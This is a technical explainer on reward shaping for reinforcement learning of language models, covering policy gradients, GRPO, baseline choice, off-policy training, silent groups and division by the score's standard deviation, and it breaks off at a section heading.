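# Reward shaping for language-model reinforcement learning: ranked and baseline-subtracted rewards and the behaviour they encourage

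## From a task score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly to make them better at mathematics, coding, or giving answers people prefer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces the process to four steps: collecting prompts, having the model write several responses to each, having people or a checking program label the responses, and fine-tuning the model on the result.

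Training code seldom uses the label unchanged in that last step. It usually compares the label with the scores of other responses, often rescales the difference, and in some methods keeps only the ranking. Reward shaping, in the broad sense, covers all of these operations. The score affects the model's parameters only through them, and a poor choice of operation can push the model towards behaviour that the original score did not reward.

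### Sampling and scoring

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling code draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model amounts to a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

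$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \log \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) + \dots$$

A single forward pass through the network computes this quantity, which is differentiable in $\theta$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that these two properties are most of what is needed to extend the theory from robots and games to text.

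Each completed response receives a raw score, $R(x,y)$. The score might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, or it might be the share of unit tests that a program passes. For qualities that no program can check, developers use a reward model, a second network usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard method models the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would fit the human choices equally well. A score of 3.2 from such a model therefore means very little unless it is compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

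The comparison uses two sets of responses. The group is the $G$ responses that the policy samples for one prompt in one training step, and the batch is all responses to all prompts in that step.

### The policy-gradient rule

Suppose the aim is to raise the expected score, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Calculus gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

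$$= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second line uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. This replaces a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible to compute, with the third line's average over the policy's own responses, which a few samples can estimate. The derivation never differentiates the score, so the score can come from a compiler or a person.

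*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the rule as REINFORCE, in a slightly more general form that weights each sample by $r - b$, the reward minus a baseline. Williams proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output.

In practice the update for $N$ sampled responses is

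$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that would make response $i$ likelier, and $A_i$ is the advantage, the signed weight that sets how far to go and which way. A positive advantage makes the response likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. Davis and Recht note how close this is to supervised learning. The gradient is the one a developer would use to make the model imitate a given text, except that the model wrote the text and the weight can be negative.

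(Textbooks define the advantage more strictly, as the expected return after an action minus the average return from the same situation. Language-model practitioners use the word for whatever weight ends up in the update, and that looser usage is the convenient one when the weight itself is in question.)

### Four responses to one prompt

For example, a prompt might have a group of four responses, each scored between 0 and 1. Three are mediocre and very similar, and the fourth is far better.

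| Response | Raw score | Minus the group mean (0.63) | Then divided by the group standard deviation (0.186) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | -0.13 | -0.70 |
| B | 0.52 | -0.11 | -0.59 |
| C | 0.55 | -0.08 | -0.43 |
| D | 0.95 | +0.32 | +1.72 |

With the raw scores as weights, the update would push all four responses up, D less than twice as hard as A. Because probabilities must sum to one, these pushes partly offset each other, and over many samples the better responses become more likely. But most of a single step is an upward push shared by all four responses, which carries no information about which was better. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared push, so the four weights sum to zero and the update pushes D up and the other three down.

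Each response's advantage depends on the other responses in the group. If the policy had sampled only A, B and C, their mean would have been about 0.52 and C's advantage roughly +0.03. Adding D makes C's advantage negative, so training discourages C even though its text and score are the same. If all four responses had scored 0.55, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt in that step. Such a group is called a silent group, and it is common when the score can only be 0 or 1.

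### The GRPO procedure

The last column of the table is the advantage in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the method most later variants modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round runs as follows:

1. Store a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and sample $G$ responses from it for each prompt.
2. Score every response with the checker or reward model.
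3. Within each group, compute $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's own scores.
4. Attach $A_i$ to every token of response $i$.
5. Adjust the parameters to raise the objective below, then start again with the new policy.

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{m_{i,1}+m_{i,2}+\dots+m_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}A_i\big)$$

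Here $|y_i|$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of that token under the current parameters divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or to lower it further once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if the advantage is negative. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. It subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two, which measures how much their distributions differ.

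At the first parameter update of a round, every ratio equals 1, so the gradient of $\rho A$ is $A\,\nabla \log \pi$. GRPO therefore starts from the policy-gradient rule with a particular advantage and adds two restraints. One of them, clipping, never activates when the trainer makes only one update per set of samples, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training. *DeepSeekMath* describes this setting, with 64 responses per question, so clipping could not have affected its main run. That run raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

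The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over a response's tokens, so the same advantage gets ten times as much weight per token in a 200-token response as in a 2,000-token one.

GRPO was attractive partly because it needs less memory than its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the final score from a partial response. Lambert estimates that each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes, or 56 for the four models that PPO keeps in memory. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's mean score in place of its prediction. Unlike the critic, however, the group mean cannot give different tokens in a response different advantages.

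### One number for thousands of tokens

Response D's score of 0.95 has become a shaped reward of +0.32 and then an advantage of +1.72, which applies equally to every token in the response. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state as a theorem that when the only reward arrives at the end, the decisive step of an argument and the filler around it get identical credit. They call this a failure of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions earned a reward.

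*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) treats the uniform weight as a noisy estimate of each token's contribution rather than a systematic error, so "failure" is arguably too strong a word. The paper gives an example of two responses that share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last. One has a positive advantage and the other a negative one, so the shared tokens receive opposite pushes. In a group of just those two, the pushes cancel, as they should. If the policy samples only one of them, the shared tokens take the full push in one direction. Treating this as noise fits the derivation above, in which the average update is correct for every token.

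The noise can be much larger than the signal, though. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) models a response's advantage as the sum of hidden contributions, one per token. The update for each token then includes every other token's contribution as well as its own. If 1,000 tokens contributed independently and with equal variance, the noise in each token's update would have 999 times the variance of that token's own contribution.

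The harm from giving every token equal credit depends on the length of the response. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, calls equal weighting a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. Easy mathematics problems take around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek's R1 model averaged about 23,000 on a 2025 competition. Agents that call tools over many turns can use more than 100,000, and dozens of sound actions may then receive the same penalty as one wrong call made before them. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports what appears to be this problem in small models trained with GRPO on Sokoban, Sudoku and a simulated web shop. With equal credit, the models often learned a useful policy midway through training and then lost it. Reweighting the tokens either prevented the late drop or helped the policy recover.

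*DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that assigns credit more finely by scoring each reasoning step. But the transformations that developers usually apply to rewards act on one number per response. They cannot show which tokens mattered, and any distortion they introduce affects every token in the response.

### Where the transformations came from

The article in which Williams introduced the rule already includes a baseline, a running average of past rewards that is subtracted from each new one. He credits the idea to Richard Sutton's work of 1984. Williams's theorem holds for every admissible baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one. He wanted one because, in experiments, adaptive baselines greatly sped up learning and sometimes changed how a run turned out. In one of his test problems, the learner draws numbers from a bell curve and adjusts the curve's centre and width. With non-negative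 rewards and no baseline, every draw counts as a success, and the width could shrink to zero before the centre reached any local maximum of the reward.

Rank transforms come from evolution strategies, which improve a solution by generating random variants, scoring each, and shifting the search towards the better ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) derives that shift with the same logarithm identity that Williams used, then replaces each variant's score with a fixed value for its rank. Any change to the scores that preserves their order therefore leaves the search unchanged. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains that extreme scores would otherwise distort the gradient disproportionately and could make the search settle too early. It also notes that the choice of shaping function is arbitrary and is another setting to tune. *Evolution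 Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) kept the rank transform when training neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, and reported that it removed the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to get stuck in local optima early on. In the four-response example, ranking would treat D's score of 0.95 the same as 0.56.

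GRPO, introduced in 2024, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Shen and colleagues place it in a family of methods that don't use a critic. Another method in the family subtracts a leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean score of the other responses in the group, and a third subtracts the score of the model's single most predictable response. GRPO differs from both because it divides by the standard deviation.

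### Less noise, or a different goal

Reward transformations such as ranking and baseline subtraction were promoted for their speed, robustness to outliers and memory savings, none of which is a reason to want a different policy at the end of training. Even so, a transformation may change which policy training moves towards rather than only reduce the noise in the update, so each one needs to be checked.

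The test is what happens on average over many samples. A transformation that only reduces noise leaves the average update pointing along the gradient of the expected raw score, as subtracting an independent baseline does. If the average update points elsewhere, training is climbing a different hill. Bonuses usually have that effect, apart from a special construction known as potential-based shaping. (Noise still matters to where a finite run ends up, as Williams's collapsing bell curve shows.)

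For scores of 0 or 1, Davis and Recht write that designers typically justify their choice of advantage as variance reduction, when in fact it determines the objective. One simple method discards wrong answers and averages the log-probability gradient over the correct ones. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. With many samples, this method follows the gradient of $\log p$, which equals $\nabla p / p$, while the plain rule follows $\nabla p$. The method therefore multiplies the gradient by 100 for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, but only by 2 for one that it solves half the time. This weights the harder prompt fifty times more heavily, though nobody set out to do so. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also reweights prompts, but less steeply.

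Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain one. With a single prompt, raising $\log p$ and raising $p$ are the same problem, and a model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would reach the same optimum under either. But real models have limited capacity and training time, which have to be divided among prompts, so the weighting probably matters more in practice than in that ideal case.

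The reassurance also depends on scores being 0 or 1. Suppose one policy always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.50 three-quarters of the time and 0.95 the rest, averaging about 0.61. The second policy is better by average score, but the first is better by head-to-head comparison because its response wins three times out of four.

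## Choosing the baseline to subtract

Williams's result that an independent baseline leaves the average update unchanged has a one-line proof. Take any number $b$ that does not depend on the response $y$. Its contribution to the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

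because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1. A push that every response shares cancels out over many samples. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on earlier training steps, or on other responses that the policy sampled independently, but not on $y$ itself.

The choice among such baselines therefore comes down to noise, at least while the policy learns from its own fresh responses.

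### Five baselines on two prompts

Suppose a batch holds two prompts with two responses each. The responses to the easy prompt score 0.9 and 0.8, and those to the hard prompt score 0.2 and 0.1.

| Baseline | Easy, 0.9 | Easy, 0.8 | Hard, 0.2 | Hard, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Running average of past scores (say 0.40) | +0.50 | +0.40 | -0.20 | -0.30 |
| Batch mean (0.50) | +0.40 | +0.30 | -0.30 | -0.40 |
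| Group mean (0.85 and 0.15) | +0.05 | -0.05 | +0.05 | -0.05 |
| Leave-one-out mean | +0.10 | -0.10 | +0.10 | -0.10 |

The running average meets the condition because it comes from earlier steps. *Back to Basics* (2024), which argued for using REINFORCE on language models, calls it a strong choice that adds no parameters. But it lags behind an improving policy and doesn't account for how hard each prompt is.

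The group mean appears to break the condition, because it includes the score of the response it judges. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof that this does no harm. Let $b_i$ be the mean score of the other $G-1$ responses. The group's total score is $R_i + (G-1)b_i$, so

$$R_i - \text{mean} = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

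The right-hand side is the leave-one-out advantage times a constant. In the table the constant is 1/2, which turns 0.10 into 0.05. If every group has the same size, the constant only makes the step smaller. If the group size varies, centring on the group mean gives small groups less weight (1/2 for a pair, 15/16 for a group of 16). The leave-one-out baseline avoids this. The same algebra applies to the batch mean, with the batch size in place of $G$. All of this assumes that a response's score does not depend on the other responses in its group.

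### Why the batch mean is noisy

Subtracting the batch mean gives the worse answer to the easy prompt +0.30 and the better answer to the hard prompt −0.30, so the update pushes the first up and the second down. The update is still right on average. Compared with the group mean, the batch mean adds 0.35 to both answers to the easy prompt and takes 0.35 from both answers to the hard one. Shifts shared by all answers to a prompt cancel over many samples, leaving the preference for the better answer to each prompt.

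The shared pushes don't cancel in a single step, and each is seven times the useful weight of 0.05. The squares of the four weights sum to 0.50 with the batch mean and 0.01 with the group mean, so 98% of the squared weight with the batch mean reflects which prompt was easier.

In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to add useful terms to search queries and documents. Their score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. They tried REINFORCE++, which normalises scores over the whole batch, but queries differed so much in difficulty that the rewrites of a single query often received all positive or all negative advantages. In tests with a dense retriever, which matches texts by their vector representations,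 the model did worse than it had before training.

Subtracting the group mean, without any division, worked best. It reached 0.403 with a keyword retriever and 0.384 with the dense one, up from 0.363 and 0.371 before training. REINFORCE++ also divides by the batch's standard deviation, but that rescales all the weights by the same factor, so it cannot be why they had the same sign. The experiment covered one base model and at most 300 training steps. The best version also rescaled the advantages for queries and documents separately, which itself made a considerable difference.

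The group mean requires several responses to every prompt. *BASIS* (2026) samples only one and estimates its baseline from information shared across the batch. It beat REINFORCE with no baseline by up to 44.8 percentage points and REINFORCE++ by up to 9.5, and it roughly matched methods that sample eight responses per prompt. Some of the runs without a baseline collapsed, losing accuracy as training went on, which probably explains the largest gaps. It seems important that the baseline suits the prompt, wherever it comes from.

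Even a prompt's exact mean score need not be the least noisy baseline. Minimising the variance of the update gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\,R(x,y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}$$

which is an average score that counts responses with large gradients more heavily. The difference can be dramatic in a toy case. Let a policy with one parameter choose between a correct response, with probability 0.9, and a wrong one. The wrong response's gradient is nine times as large. Subtracting the mean score of 0.9 puts most of the weight on that rare, large gradient, and makes the variance of the update 64 times what it is with no baseline at all. The best baseline here is 0.1. A language model spreads its probability over vastly more responses, so the effect is presumably much weaker, but nothing guarantees that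 the mean is best. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives a practical version of the optimal baseline. In tests on mathematics, it reports steadier training and more varied, less repetitive outputs.

### Learning from old responses

The cancellation proof averages over responses from the current policy, but trainers often use responses from a different one, such as an older copy of the model. This is called off-policy training. They may make several updates with one set of samples, or keep generating with an old copy while the new one trains. Scoring can also take minutes or hours when the task involves running code or browsing the web, and the model may have been updated by then.

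If the responses come from an older policy $\mu$, subtracting $b$ adds $-b\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ to the average update, which is no longer zero. The expectation points towards imitating $\mu$, so raising the baseline moves the policy away from the old responses and lowering it moves the policy towards them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets a lowered baseline as an extra term that makes the policy imitate the older one.

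So the baseline now affects what the policy learns, because it determines which responses count as failures. With scores of 0 or 1, a baseline of 0 trains the policy only to imitate correct responses, while a baseline of 1 trains it only to make wrong ones less likely.

Lowering a response's probability is riskier than raising it. In on-policy training, a response that has become improbable stops being sampled, so training stops pushing it down, but stored data keep it in the batch however improbable it gets. Since the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero, training can always improve the objective by lowering the probability further. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that without safeguards this eventually produces degenerate behaviour. It adds that the usual remedies (early stopping, a suitable baseline and a KL penalty) all work by partly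 ignoring the failures, which limits how much the policy can learn from old data. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance within groups, where positive and negative responses can contribute very different amounts to the loss once the policy has changed, even though the advantages still sum to zero.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where training ends up for each baseline $V$. They analysed a policy that has a separate adjustable value for every response, trained on responses from a fixed $\mu$ whose mean score is $V^\mu$. If $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the policy converges to

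$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(R(y)-V)-\tau,\ 0\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where $\tau$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy scores at least as well as $\mu$ on average and usually keeps many responses in play. If $V$ equals $V^\mu$, only the response with the largest $\mu(y)(R(y)-V)$ survives (or several, if they tie).

To see how the baseline changes the outcome, suppose three responses score 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the old policy's mean score is 0.64.

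| Policy | Response scoring 0.5 | Response scoring 0.8 | Response scoring 1.0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.64 |
| After training, baseline 0 | 46.9% | 37.5% | 15.6% | 0.69 |
| After training, baseline 0.5 | 0% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.87 |
| After training, baseline 0.64 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

Raising the baseline increases the average score up to a baseline of 0.5 and lowers it after that. When the baseline is between 0.625 and the mean, the new policy produces only the response scoring 0.8, because the old policy produced it three times as often as the best response. Later rounds can't recover the best response, since the policy no longer produces it.

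Arnal and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options, and then in language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with eight responses per prompt, scoring correct answers +1 and wrong ones -1. They updated the policy that generated the responses only every 250 steps. The baseline was the group mean plus a constant shift. Training accuracy tended to rise as the shift approached zero from below, but collapsed once the shift reached zero. All seven runs with no shift collapsed, while a shift of -0.1 made training more stable. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model supported these conclusions. The training used very old data and no clipping or KL penalty, so the results don't imply that ordinary GRPO will collapse.

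The appropriate shift depends on the scale of the scores. A shift of -0.1 on a scale from -1 to +1 corresponds to -0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights for 0-or-1 scores. If a share $p$ of the group is correct and the shift is $\delta$, correct responses get $1-p-\delta$ and wrong ones get $-(p+\delta)$. A negative shift gives wrong responses a positive weight whenever $p$ is smaller than $|\delta|$. With eight responses and a shift of -0.05, this happens only when all eight are wrong, and the update then reinforces all of them.

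In a separate comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that lowering the baseline modestly improved the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks, to 48.4 from 46.4 for GRPO. The lowered baseline scored 9.0 points higher than GRPO on MATH500, 5.4 higher on GSM8K and 3.4 higher on a set of olympiad problems, but 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on each of the three sets drawn from the AMC and AIME, two American school competitions.

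The group mean can be the right baseline for old data if training also includes a KL penalty. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked which off-policy updates would leave the best policy in place once training had reached it. Weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one achieves this, but the variance of the ratio typically grows exponentially with the length of the response. The alternative is to subtract the KL penalty from each score before centring. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

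$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = V^*(x)$$

for every response that the reference model can produce, where $V^*(x)$ is a constant for the prompt. All responses then have the same penalised score. Subtracting the mean gives each of them an advantage of zero, whichever policy wrote them.

This guarantee requires old data that cover everything the policy might try. Cao and colleagues show that shifting the baseline by a constant relaxes this requirement, because it makes training more conservative about responses that are rare in the data. The data then need to cover only the policy that the trained policy is meant to match. The case for lowering the baseline is therefore strongest when the data are old and cover a narrow range of responses.

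### Rewards with a cliff

How the baseline treats failures can also matter in on-policy training when a small change in behaviour drops the score to zero. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied simulated auctions in which the most profitable bid is just above the rival's and any lower bid earns nothing. A coding score that falls to zero whenever the program fails to compile has a similar shape. An update that overshoots the threshold leaves the policy with mostly zero scores. Without a baseline, these scores contribute nothing to the update, so there is little to correct the policy. Subtracting a positive baseline gives them a negative weight, so they count as failures.

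In one set of runs, a learned baseline made the drops in reward much rarer, but runs with a learning rate ten times higher still failed. Under a different policy design, runs failed with or without the baseline. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a baseline helps while the policy still samples some successes. Once it samples only failures, they all get negative weights, which give no consistent direction for recovery. The experiments used small simulated bidders rather than language models.

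### Silent groups

A group mean runs into the same dead end one prompt at a time, whenever a group falls silent. For scores of 0 or 1 and a success probability $p$, all $G$ responses are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, this is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time.

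Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They estimated that 44% of groups would be silent at $G=8$. This share falls slowly as groups get larger, to 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits well. The figures describe one fixed model, and the silent share can rise during training as the policy masters more prompts.

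They also describe 11.2% of the problems as giving no training signal at any group size, because the model solved them either always or never. The true share is probably lower. The success rates come from 64 attempts per problem, and a problem that the model solves 1% of the time would go unsolved in all 64 about half the time.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups, in which every response gets the same reward, and samples more until the batch contains only mixed ones. This fills the batch with usable comparisons but requires extra generation. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 one-parameter prompts, the DAPO rule raised success on the hardest prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. Judging responses against a fixed reference value instead gives unanimous groups a nonzero update, and ranking the responses on a finer measure can do the same.

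Discarding may change the objective, depending on where the replacements come from. If the trainer draws new prompts at random, the average update grows but keeps its direction, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Retrying the same prompt until a mixed group appears multiplies that prompt's average update by $1/(1-P(\text{silent}))$. At $G=8$ this factor is about 3 for a prompt with a 5% success rate and about 1 for one with a 50% rate, so retrying shifts training towards very hard and very easy prompts.

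### Misjudged advantages in the groups that remain

The mean of a mixed group can misrepresent the policy's success rate on the prompt. A mixed group of eight contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 12.5%, even if the policy solves the prompt only 5% of the time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem based on this observation. It compares the advantage computed from the group mean $\hat{p}$ with the advantage $R_i - p$ computed from the true success rate $p$. The difference is $p - \hat{p}$ for every response in the group, so the proof requires only the average of $\hat{p}$ over mixed groups.

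Over all groups, $\hat{p}$ averages $p$. All-wrong groups add nothing to that average, and all-correct groups add $p^G$. Removing both and dividing by the probability of a mixed group gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p} \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[p - \hat{p} \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p(1-p)\big[p^{G-1} - (1-p)^{G-1}\big]}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

The bracket is negative when $p$ is below one half and positive when $p$ is above one half. So the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low on hard prompts, and the opposite is true on easy prompts. At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, the average baseline in mixed groups is 0.149, about three times the true rate.

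Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little weight to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. Their formulas support a narrower reading. For a correct answer, the average advantage in mixed groups is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}$$

On a hard prompt, $p^{G-1}$ is almost zero, so the shortfall for correct answers comes almost entirely from the factor $(G-1)/G$ in the leave-one-out proof, which applies to every prompt. At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, a correct answer gets 0.83 on average instead of 0.95. Wrong answers are distorted more, getting -0.145 instead of -0.05. This larger distortion disappears when averaging over all groups, because wrong answers in silent groups get zero. Yang and colleagues also state that the error is zero when silent groups are included in the average. The theorem is correct, but it does not show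 that subtracting the group mean pushes training in the wrong direction.

The results of their empirical check are also mixed. From each of two datasets, they took 50 prompts that the model had answered correctly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 responses to each prompt. The success rate over those responses was below one in eight for 24 prompts in one dataset and 15 in the other. So for most of the prompts, the group of eight had not overstated the success rate.

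The correction they propose, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's overall success rate and treats a prompt as hard if its group mean falls below $C$. It then multiplies each advantage by

$$\Phi = \lambda\,\exp\big(\pm\,|\hat{p} - C|\big)$$

The sign is positive for correct answers to hard prompts and wrong answers to easy ones, and negative otherwise. Suppose one response in eight is correct, $C$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1.3. Before division by the standard deviation, the correct answer's weight rises from 0.875 to 1.66, while each wrong answer's weight changes from -0.125 to -0.11. The weights now have a positive sum instead of summing to zero, so the group gets a net upward push.

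In the reported results, HA-DW raised GRPO's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 49.6 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a small Llama model. Over five runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, every benchmark improved, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. HA-DW led to longer responses, but it still scored 48.0 against GRPO's 46.5 when both generated the same total number of tokens. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW raised the average only to about 47.0.

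It is less clear that the gains come from removing a bias. With $\lambda=1$ the average was 47.4, so more than half of the improvement appeared only when $\lambda$ rose to 1.3. But $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage equally, and the optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, which should largely cancel the effect of $\lambda$. A simpler explanation for the rest is that HA-DW gives more weight to rare successes on hard prompts, which happens to help. This weighting also makes training more dependent on an accurate checker. When Yang and colleagues flipped the scores on some of the hard prompts, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

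## Whether to divide by the spread of the scores

GRPO divides the centred scores by the group's standard deviation, which rescales a prompt's whole update. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged because the term it adds averages to zero, but division has no such guarantee. When the responses to a prompt have nearly equal scores, the standard deviation is small and the update grows. Division therefore changes how much weight progress on one prompt gets relative to progress on another.

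### The objective behind the division

Suppose a checker scores each response 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. The expected score is $p$ itself, so subtracting the mean leaves an average update along $\nabla_\theta p$. Scores of 0 or 1 with mean $p$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a very large group, the division therefore turns the average update into

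$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is the gradient of a function $h(p)$ whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Substituting $p = \sin^2\phi$ identifies it. The root becomes $\sin\phi\cos\phi$ and $dp$ becomes $2\sin\phi\cos\phi\,d\phi$, so $dh = 2\,d\phi$ and

$$h(p) = 2\phi = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Davis and Recht reach the same result by differentiating the arcsine. Mean-only GRPO, such as the variant called Dr. GRPO, omits the division and performs gradient ascent on the average of $p$ over prompts, while GRPO with the division approximately performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

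The derivative of $h$ is the weight that training puts on a small gain in a prompt's success rate. Only the ratios within a column of the table matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. In the last two columns, the divisor is the group's mean score instead.

| Success rate | No division | Standard deviation, very large group | Standard deviation, group of 8 | Mean, very large group | Mean, group of 8 |
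|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 20.0 | 6.03 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Bay and Yearick point out that statisticians have long used the arcsine transform to keep the variance of a success rate nearly constant. A success rate measured over $G$ attempts has variance $p(1-p)/G$, which depends on $p$. After the transform, the variance is close to $1/G$ whatever $p$ is. GRPO thus weights a gain roughly by how easy it would be to detect against sampling noise. A rise from 5% to 6% is easier to detect than a rise from 50% to 51%, so it gets more weight. It isn't obvious that this weighting is desirable for training a model.

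### What changes in a group of eight

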